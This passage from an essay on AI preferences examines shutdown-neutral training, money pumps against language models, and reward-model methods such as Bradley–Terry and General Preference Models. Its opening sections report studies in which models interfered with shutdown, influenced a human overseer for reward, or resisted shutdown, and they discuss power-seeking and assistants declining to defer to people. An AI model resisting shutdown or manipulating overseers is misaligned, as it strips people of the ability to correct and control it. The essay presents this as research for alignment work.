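The first two columns of figures are average probabilities, and the last is a share of questions. The researchers define a lack of preference as choosing at random, but an even split has several possible explanations. Indifference is unlikely, because the models chose the longer trajectory only half the time even though it offered a higher score. A model that mixed two rankings, one always favouring longer trajectories and the other always favouring shorter ones, would produce the same split. But it would make a sacrifice to delay shutdown about half the time, because it would always do so under the first ranking and never under the second. The trained models did so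 less often, which counts in favour of neutrality. They still did so fairly often, though, and a model with a 30% chance of interfering with shutdown on each occasion will probably interfere before long.

An earlier test, in the April version, gives weaker evidence. Models could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer. A smaller Llama model did this in 91% of cases after ordinary training and in 47% after the new training. But there were only two options, so a model that had learned to answer at random would also choose to influence the overseer about half the time.

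### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutrality carries a high "safety tax" in lost performance. In one maze, shutdown comes after two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to that of someone who decides not to pay taxes because he would be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes him more likely to go to jail.

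The reported gains in usefulness don't resolve this objection, because the researchers measured the share of coins the agent collected out of those it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. An agent that collects one coin out of one scores as well as an agent that collects 100 out of 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference and cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents would still be useful in the world, where they would behave like expected-utility maximisers that believe they can't affect when they will be shut down. Such an agent would work hard in whatever time it had, and people could extend that time when they wanted to. The loss of usefulness is greatest in jobs where the agent itself has to secure more time, and nobody has measured the loss in those jobs.

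Thorstad also doubts that the problem requires such a drastic solution. Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent cares only about the results of tampering with its shutdown button, not about the tampering itself. But a human request to shut down is evidence that continuing may do harm, and an agent that cares about what people want may also dislike disobeying them. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. He cites experiments in which leading models stopped resisting shutdown once the instructions were clear. An agent that obeys for these reasons could have complete preferences. However, Thornley's proposal is meant for agents whose goals have gone wrong, and we can't count on them to interpret a request so cooperatively.

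### Giving shutdown absolute priority

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, handle the shutdown instruction differently. They start with an agent that adds a utility for obeying the instruction to a utility for its task. If obeying adds 100 utility and evading shutdown adds 101 through the task, the agent evades. No finite utility for obeying prevents this for every possible task. They therefore give the instruction lexical priority, so the agent compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. What counts as obedience depends on whether the person has said "shut down" or "stay on".

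This solution gives up continuity instead of completeness. For the shutdown instruction, the agent can rank every pair of options, but no single number per option can represent its preferences over lotteries. Since there is no money pump for continuity, the argument from dominated outcomes gives the agent no reason to change. But as Bales describes, an agent that always puts obedience first will, under uncertainty, sacrifice any amount of work to reduce a tiny risk of disobeying. It might spend all its time checking that its shutdown button works. To prevent this, the designer would need to make the agent ignore such risks below some threshold, or limit the priority to cases where the outcome is certain.

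Benavoli and colleagues need incompleteness for another purpose. They model an assistant that learns what a person wants from her choices and decides whether to let her switch it off. If she is rational, the assistant always leaves her in control. But if she has to choose between options she can't rank, she may pick differently each time and appear irrational, which can weaken the assistant's reason to defer to her. An assistant that allows for options she can't rank needn't conclude that she is irrational.

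### If one utility fits a language model

If a single utility fitted everything a language model did, we could observe directly that the model behaves like a utility maximiser, and we wouldn't need money pumps as evidence. The forced-choice experiments fall well short of showing this. The fit improves with scale in Mazeika and colleagues' data, though Ajayi and colleagues' results challenge that trend. Even an excellent fit to forced choices wouldn't rule out gaps in the model's preferences.

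A good fit also wouldn't show that a model is likely to seek power. In the writing competition described earlier, models wrote no better for outcomes they ranked highly. A utility function that predicts which of two descriptions a model will pick, but has no effect on how hard it works, gives it no motive to avoid shutdown. To show that a model is likely to seek power, one would need evidence that the same utilities govern long series of actions and are higher when the model stays in operation.

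### If a mixture fits

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that language models are bound to have intransitive preferences because they choose the most likely words instead of the most valuable action. His example is in effect a mixture of orderings. A model gives 40% of its probability to the ranking ABC and 20% each to BCA, CAB and CBA. It therefore gives 60% to A over B, 60% to B over C and 60% to C over A. If it always gives the more likely answer, it will follow this cycle and pay a small amount for each swap.

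But cycles aren't inevitable for a model that always gives its most likely answer. If one ranking has more than half the probability, the more likely answer always agrees with it, so no cycle can occur. A mixture of two rankings can't produce a cycle either, unless they have exactly equal weight and the model breaks ties inconsistently. Goldstein's argument requires the model to spread its probability over enough rankings that conflict in the right way. Whether a model does this depends on the options. For example, cycles were very rare in GPT-5.1's choices between teaching scenarios. But rarity offers little protection against a trader who can question a model freely, because the trader needs to find only one stable cycle to exploit it.

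Goldstein adds that models are easier to exploit when they sample their answers, since any two rankings can then produce inconsistent choices. This is true, but noise also makes a model with a single utility easier to exploit. Suppose a model will pay $1 to exchange the mountains for the city 30% of the time, and $1 to switch back 30% of the time. A trader who repeats each offer in a new conversation until the model accepts can collect dollars indefinitely. Such losses would show that the model's choices are random, but not that its preferences are intransitive, incomplete or mixed.

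Goldstein's result relies on new conversations, and he concedes that it may not hold within a single one, where the model can read its earlier choices and make later ones agree with them. He suggests that each conversation might have its own agent, with its own coherent preferences. This limitation weakens his hope that people could use money pumps to strip a dangerous model of its resources, because a model carrying out a long plan would probably keep a record of its trades.

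### If a model has gaps, and what separate answers can show

A language model with incomplete preferences could avoid dominated outcomes if it remembered the options it had given up. Without that memory, it would have to use a fixed rule to avoid them wherever its preferences had gaps, and so would behave as if its preferences were complete. The pressure towards completeness should therefore be stronger on a model that handles each request separately than on an agent with a long memory. One might expect the opposite if more advanced agents were more coherent.

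Trades made in separate conversations can add up to a loss when the conversations share resources. A company might let thousands of copies of a model make purchases from one account. If one copy gives up W+ for C and another gives up C for W, the company loses $20, even though neither copy acted against its own preferences. Pairwise answers from separate prompts are good evidence about this kind of loss.

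Answers to isolated questions are poor evidence about how a single agent would make a series of trades. Thornley's policy affects a choice only when the agent has already turned something down, and a question in a new conversation has no such history. An agent that follows the policy may therefore answer every isolated question the same way as an agent that anyone could exploit.

A researcher could create the history in an experiment. Suppose a model picks C and W equally often in isolation. The researcher gives the model W+, offers to exchange W+ for C and, if the model accepts, offers to exchange C for W in the same conversation.

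| Hypothesis | Takes W over C in isolation | Takes W after giving up W+ for C |
|---|---|---|
| One utility with fresh noise for each answer | Half the time | Half the time |
| Mixture, with a new ranking for each answer | Half the time | Half the time |
| Mixture, with one ranking for the whole conversation | Half the time | Never |
| Gaps, with an arbitrary pick each time | Half the time | Half the time |
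| Gaps, with Thornley's policy | Half the time | Never |

A fixed ranking gives the same result as Thornley's policy because any ranking that puts C above W+ must also put C above W. The experiment would therefore not show whether a model has gaps, only whether it can be led into a loss, which is the subject of the argument's first premise. The forced-choice studies described in earlier sections did not offer models a series of trades like this.

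## What each model implies for training reward models

Developers use pairwise choices to train language models as well as to study them. A judge picks the better of two answers to a prompt, and a reward model learns from many such picks how to score answers during training. The judges were originally people, but developers increasingly use language models too. For example, *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 550,000 pairs, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. Any gaps, conflicts or cycles in a judging model's preferences can therefore affect the next model's training.

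### The Bradley–Terry loss

Suppose the reward model gives a score of r₁ to the answer the judge picked and r₂ to the other. The Bradley–Terry loss for this pair is

−ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d).

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the judge's pick. It is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the pick scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if the pick scores 2 lower. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the label doesn't record which qualities decided the choice or how much each one counted.

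*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) notes that developers typically compare each answer only once. That is too little data to estimate every score separately, so the reward model has to learn which features of a text make it likely to win. Because answers are rarely compared again, the data also hardly ever contain a complete cycle or a small-improvement test. Conflicts among the judgments show up only as choices the reward model fails to predict.

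To train the language model, developers usually maximise its expected score minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. If the penalty has weight β, the optimal model multiplies the original odds of giving one answer rather than another by e^(d/β), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. These odds therefore depend on how far apart the scores are, as well as on which is higher.

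### Opposite tastes and a cycle

Suppose 60% of the judgments come from people who always prefer short answers, and 40% from people who always prefer long ones. If short answers score higher by d, the average loss is

−0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln σ(−d).

This is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6, so d = ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The reward model would learn the same difference from judges who all slightly preferred short answers but wavered, or from judges who had no ranking and picked the short answer 60% of the time because it was quicker to read. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that real labels range from stable preferences to answers with no preference behind them, and that researchers don't yet have tools to tell them apart.

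Training can then turn this weak preference into a strong one, a danger that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes. If β is 0.1 and the language model originally wrote short and long answers equally often, training raises the odds of a short answer to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. This does little harm if the judges were wavering, but if they had opposite tastes, 40% of people will almost always get the kind of answer they dislike.

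The fit gets worse with a third option, a medium-length answer that both groups rank in the middle. The shorter answer then wins 60% of the time in all three pairs, but the best-fitting scores predict 57% for short against medium and for medium against long, and 63% for short against long. So there may be no scores that fit the pooled data perfectly, even if each judge has a complete ranking. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure as fitting one score to the average of the annotators' choice probabilities.

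In the second case, the judgments come from a mixture of three rankings like the earlier one for holidays, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives each answer as many predicted wins as it actually has. Each of the three wins two thirds of its contests against one rival and one third against the other, which is half overall, so all three get the same score. The reward model then predicts 50% for every pair, with a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A model that knew the true frequencies would have a loss of

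−(2/3) ln(2/3) − (1/3) ln(1/3) ≈ 0.637.

Equal scores are harmless, because they leave the language model's choice among the three answers unchanged. But the scores come out equal only if judges compare all three pairs equally often. If the data contain only A against B and B against C, the fit puts A above B and B above C by ln 2 each, so it predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when A actually wins a third of the time. The developers would then train the language model to prefer A. If a different pair had been missing, they would have trained it to prefer B or C.

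### How forced answers mislead the learner

As mentioned earlier, a rational person who must choose between options she can't rank may look irrational to a learner that assumes a single utility. To prove this, Benavoli and colleagues suppose that she settles each hard choice by weighting her two utilities, u and v, and that the weight varies a little from one choice to the next. If the weight on u has mean t and standard deviation τ, she picks x over y with a probability of about

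Φ( [tΔu + (1 − t)Δv] / (τ|Δu − Δv|) ),

where Δu and Δv are the differences between x and y on each utility. Take Ana's holidays again, with t = 0.55 and τ = 0.1. The walking week beats the city week by 6 on u and loses by 6 on v, so she picks it 69% of the time. With the extra $20 she picks it over the city week 91% of the time. She always picks the walking week with the $20 over the same week without it, because both utilities favour it by the same amount and the denominator is zero. To the learner, she has the utility 0.55u + 0.45v and makes mistakes, though she has never acted against a preference.

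In the model, an assistant that is certain of Ana's utility and thinks she makes mistakes gains nothing by deferring to her. In 1,000 simulations with noisy choices, an assistant that kept only a single best estimate of the utility never deferred. Standard reward models also produce single best estimates. If Ana is allowed to report that she can't rank two options, and the assistant keeps her utilities separate, then deferring to her is never dominated so long as she is rational. This doesn't guarantee that the assistant will defer, since it may have no ranking between deferring and acting on its own.

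Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who judges by several priorities, each with its own weight. For any two options, the model adds up the weighted evidence on each side. If there is little evidence on either side, the person is indifferent. If there is a lot on both sides and it nearly balances, she is in conflict, as when she must choose whether a runaway trolley hits her mother or a thousand strangers. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which neither indifference nor conflict occurs and each priority can be applied to one decision at a time. In interviews where 20 people each talked through three choices between kidney patients, 18 showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard.

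Flanigan and Si then simulated people who had to answer even when undecided, and estimated those people's weights with a learner that assumed the Bradley–Terry model. They used the learned weights to choose one of five candidates for a benefit. The table shows how much of the available utility those choices lost.

| What people did when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
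| Followed their most important relevant priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average results give some support to using a single score, because the estimated weights usually pointed in roughly the right direction. The worst cases matter more for a language model, because training pushes it towards answers with extreme scores, which may include those the reward model gets most wrong.

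Allowing people to say they were undecided made learning much faster. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale from 0 to 2. It was 0.16 when people resolved every hard choice exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and 0.34 when the learner threw away the questions people couldn't answer. An "undecided" answer shows that the two sides are close, which narrows down the weights from both directions, while a pick shows only which side has more weight. It hardly mattered whether people distinguished conflict from indifference.

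These simulated people reported their indecision accurately, whereas real people might say "undecided" to save effort. The learner also chose its own questions, and Flanigan and Si suspect that random questions would bring smaller gains. The rule it learned still maximised one weighted sum, so indecision helped to estimate a single utility but was not part of the final rule.

Pairwise judgments can't express some priorities. Suppose a judge wants two people to share two prizes equally. If asked who should get the first prize, she can't say, because it depends on who gets the second. If she also slightly favours a relative, her judgments will reveal only that preference, and a learner will give the relative both prizes. Similarly, a reward model that scores one answer at a time can't capture any wish about the whole set of answers, such as variety.

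### Ties and "cannot compare"

The simplest change is to let judges call a tie. In a standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of picking i over j is

1 / (1 + k e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)),

with k greater than 1, and whatever probability remains goes to a tie. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, sets k to 5, so two videos with equal scores tie two thirds of the time. The ordinary loss often puts tied videos well apart, while this one keeps their scores close together. An even simpler method counts a tie as half a win for each side. *RENEW* (2026) tried this on models that learn to predict how simple puzzles unfold, and the effects were small and inconsistent.

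Both methods suit a judge who has one utility and is indifferent or can't see small differences, and the policy can keep maximising the score. They don't suit a judge with preferential gaps. If Ana prefers the walking week with $20 to the walking week alone, but calls each of them a tie with the city week, the fitted score for the city week will lie halfway between the other two, even though nothing in her preferences puts it there.

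Benavoli and colleagues show how a learner could use a separate "cannot compare" answer. A judge sees a set of options and keeps every one that she can't reject. The learner then looks for several utilities that explain what she kept. In their example, the learner recovered the shape of two hidden utilities from 100 such choices, though they told it in advance that there were two. A policy trained this way has no single quantity to maximise. It could write any undominated answer, ask the user, or keep its original answer unless a change scores higher on every utility, which is Bewley's inertia rule again. This method takes more work from judges and makes estimation harder.

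Benchmarks give developers little reason to build reward models that can represent gaps in preferences. Most give a reward model two or more answers and check whether it scores the designated best one highest. RewardBench 2 also includes a "Ties" category of questions with several correct answers. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), which tests whether Bradley–Terry reward models give accurate probabilities, excludes that category because its method needs exactly one best answer. Even when the category is included, it tests for indifference, so a reward model would get no credit for representing gaps.

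### A distribution of scores for each answer

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) replaces each answer's score with a distribution of possible scores. This is meant to account for hidden context, meaning anything that affects the judgments but is missing from the data, such as who the judge was. Developers can tell from a wide distribution that judgments of the answer conflict.

The policy can then take the conflict into account. Suppose 60% of people value a short answer at 10 and a long one at 0, the other 40% do the reverse, and everyone values a medium answer at 5. The average is 6 for short answers, 4 for long ones and 5 for medium ones, so a policy that maximises the average writes short answers. A cautious policy might instead maximise the score that at least 80% of people would match or exceed, in which case it writes medium answers. The data don't determine how cautious the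 policy should be.

Giving each option a distribution of scores fits a mixture of orderings better than giving it a single score, but it doesn't capture which scores come from the same utility. The walking week is worth 8 on one of Ana's utilities and 2 on the other, and with $20 it is worth 9 and 3. If the reward model draws the two options' scores independently, the week with the money scores higher only three times in four, although Ana would choose it every time. Giving each option a range of utilities failed earlier for the same reason.

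*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses independent draws of this kind. For each answer, its reward model assigns a probability to every rating on a fixed list, and the chance that one answer beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. The distribution can have two peaks if judges disagree. The table compares the model's 32-billion-parameter version, trained only on preferences, with a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model from DeepSeek.

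| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry | Distribution of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 91.3 |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3 | 63.9 |
| PPE, correctness | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 75.6 |

The distributional model has the higher average score, but the Bradley–Terry model scores higher on both parts of PPE, including the one based on human preferences. The two also started from different language models, so the comparison can't show how much using a distribution contributed. I doubt that benchmarks of this type could show it, since they give credit for picking the winning response, not for recognising that judges disagree.

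### Several rewards

Another approach is to learn several complete rankings. One method alternates between estimating which type of judge probably made each choice and retraining a separate model for each type. But, as described earlier, different sets of rankings can produce the same choice frequencies. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify the types of judge and that rankings of at least three answers are needed. Recording which judge made which choices should also help, because one judge's choices on all three pairs in a triad amount to a ranking.

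Luo and colleagues derive several rewards without using separate types. A language model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, and an ordinary reward model takes a weighted sum of them. For every pair of answers in the data, Luo and colleagues subtract the losing answer's list from the winning answer's. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction gives a set of weights, and so a separate reward, without any judge having to say what that reward means.

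Some of the directions matched recognisable tastes. With a small Gemma model, one direction picked the more humorous answer 96.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary single reward. For user-friendliness, the figures were 79.8% and 50.6%. Each direction was the best of 100, chosen on the same questions used to score it, which inflates its score. But with about 80 questions per category, the best of 100 directions that chose at random would score only about 64%, so luck can't explain results this high. On RewardBench as a whole, the best direction scored 73.5% and the single reward 73.3%.

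For a new user, the method gives more weight to the directions that best predict a small sample of that person's choices. The policy then maximises the weighted sum. This suits a population whose members each have a complete ranking but rank answers differently. It would solve the problem of short and long answers if the developers had a sample from every user. It doesn't help when a person's ranking has gaps, because the weighted sum still ranks everything. If the conflicting rankings belong to a single judge and change from one answer to the next, they can't be matched to different users, so somebody has to choose the weights.

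The two kinds of reward can also be used together. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the error in predicted ratings also lowers an upper bound on the error in predicted pairwise choices.

### A score for each pair

None of these methods can represent a cycle in which one answer reliably beats the next. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, do this with a version of the skew-symmetric utility described earlier. In the simplest case, their General Preference Model gives each answer two numbers, a and b, and the log-odds of picking i over j are

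s(i, j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ.

Swapping i and j changes only the sign. If b is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to aᵢ − aⱼ, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Three answers form a cycle if their points (a, b) lie at equal distances from the origin and 120 degrees apart around it. Each answer then beats the next one anticlockwise. At a distance of about 0.89, each wins that comparison two times in three, and the loss falls to 0.637, the lowest attainable value. With enough pairs of numbers for each answer, the formula can be extended to fit any pattern of pairwise scores. The reward model still processes each answer only once, so comparing many answers takes little more compute than before.

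The table gives the accuracy of both types of reward model, then shows how a language model trained for three rounds with each type performed against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

| Test | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|
| Four datasets built from cycles | 50.0–62.9% | 100% |
| RewardBench, 2 billion parameters | 74.9% | 82.3% |
| RewardBench, 8 billion parameters | 90.6% | 91.9% |
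| Win rate of the trained language model | 38.6% | 41.5% |
| Win rate adjusted for length | 40.4% | 39.0% |
| Average length of its answers | 1,969 tokens | 3,249 tokens |

The first row shows what the General Preference Model can represent. It isn't evidence that cycles are common, because Zhang and colleagues built those datasets to contain them. No ranking can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right, and three of the Bradley–Terry model's four scores are close to that limit, although Zhang and colleagues say it does no better than guessing. The gains on RewardBench may come from the General Preference Model's extra flexibility, and they shrink with the larger model. They are probably not due to cycles, because each comparison there has a designated winner. The language model's higher win rate after training came with much longer answers. In all 12 comparisons of this sort,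 the General Preference Model had the higher raw win rate, but in ten it had the lower length-adjusted rate.

### Training without a best answer

If preferences are cyclic, there may be no best answer for the policy to write. Nash-style training instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

This is the unbeaten lottery from the theory of skew-symmetric utility, applied to answers. For the cycle of A, B and C, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time.

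In practice, a language model plays against itself. It writes several answers to a prompt, a preference model compares them, and training raises the probability of those that do well against the others. If the preferences form a cycle, the policy may keep changing. Once it mostly writes B, A starts to win, then C, then B again. Zhang and colleagues prove that with their method the average of the policies over T rounds approaches an unbeaten one, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Their experiments tested the individual policies from three rounds, which the theorem doesn't cover.

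Zhang and colleagues also maximise the average log-odds of winning rather than the average probability. This gives lopsided contests more influence, so the two objectives can have different solutions when the margins in a cycle are unequal.

Nash-style training fixes cycles in preferences but not disagreement between judges. If 60% of judges favour short answers and 40% favour long ones, the unbeaten policy without a penalty is to write short answers every time. The training works better with gaps, where a judge can't rank two options. Suppose Ana tosses a coin whenever she can't rank two holidays, and her options are a city week, a walking week, and the same walking week plus $20. She can't rank the city week against either version of the walking week, but she prefers the walking week with the money to the one without. Always recommending the city week is then unbeaten, as is always recommending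 the walking week with the $20, while recommending the walking week alone loses to the version with the money. The unbeaten recommendations here are exactly the undominated ones. If Ana's picks across gaps leaned to one side, the training would favour that side as if she preferred it.

### The case for a single score

The best argument for the Bradley–Terry model is that a reward model may only need to rank answers in the same order as the true reward. Sun and colleagues argue that this property, called order consistency, is enough. For example, if a developer generates 500 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, any scores that put the answers in the right order lead to the same choice. They also prove that, with enough data and some conditions on the network, a Bradley–Terry reward model converges to the true reward, apart from an added constant.

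Even the Bradley–Terry loss is optional on this view. Sun and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers to predict whether an answer had won its comparison, without showing them the other answer, and used the log-odds as a score. In more than 12,000 training runs, with six language models and two datasets, the classifiers generally led to better answers than the Bradley–Terry models, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

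These experiments don't show how well a single score works when preferences have gaps or cycles, because another reward model supplied the labels by adding noise to its own single score. The proofs likewise assume that each answer has a true reward. The same assumption affects the recommendation to compare answers to different prompts, which tend to differ more in quality. Sun and colleagues found that these comparisons improved reward models, but their simulated judge could make them easily because it had a single score. A person may well have no ranking between a good poem and a good explanation of a tax rule, and forcing her to pick one would add noise instead of removing it.

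Order consistency is also not quite enough for the usual kind of training, because the size of a score difference determines how much the language model changes. A reward model that turned a difference of 0.41 into one of 4 would keep the order but produce a much more extreme policy.

How much a single score loses depends on which account of the judgments is true. If the judgments form a cycle, no order is consistent with all of them. If they come from people with opposite tastes, the score's order is right for the majority and wrong for everyone else. If they come from a judge who cannot rank some pairs of answers, a score that respects all her clear preferences is a utility of Aumann's kind, and maximising it always leads to an undominated answer. However, the developers can no longer tell which pairs she could not rank, so they lose any signal that the language model should ask instead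 of choosing.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think this loss is serious enough to confine reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. But a single score takes little compute and is easy to use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, defends the Bradley–Terry model on the ground that it gives a simple loss function, not that it captures every source of variation in preferences. At 8 billion parameters, allowing for cyclic preferences raised accuracy on RewardBench by only 1.3 percentage points. I see little reason to give up the single score for judgments like those, where one answer is usually better. For contested questions, developers could first have the same judges compare every pair in a few hundred sets of three answers, with slightly improved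 versions of some answers and the option to decline, and use the results to choose which reward model to train.
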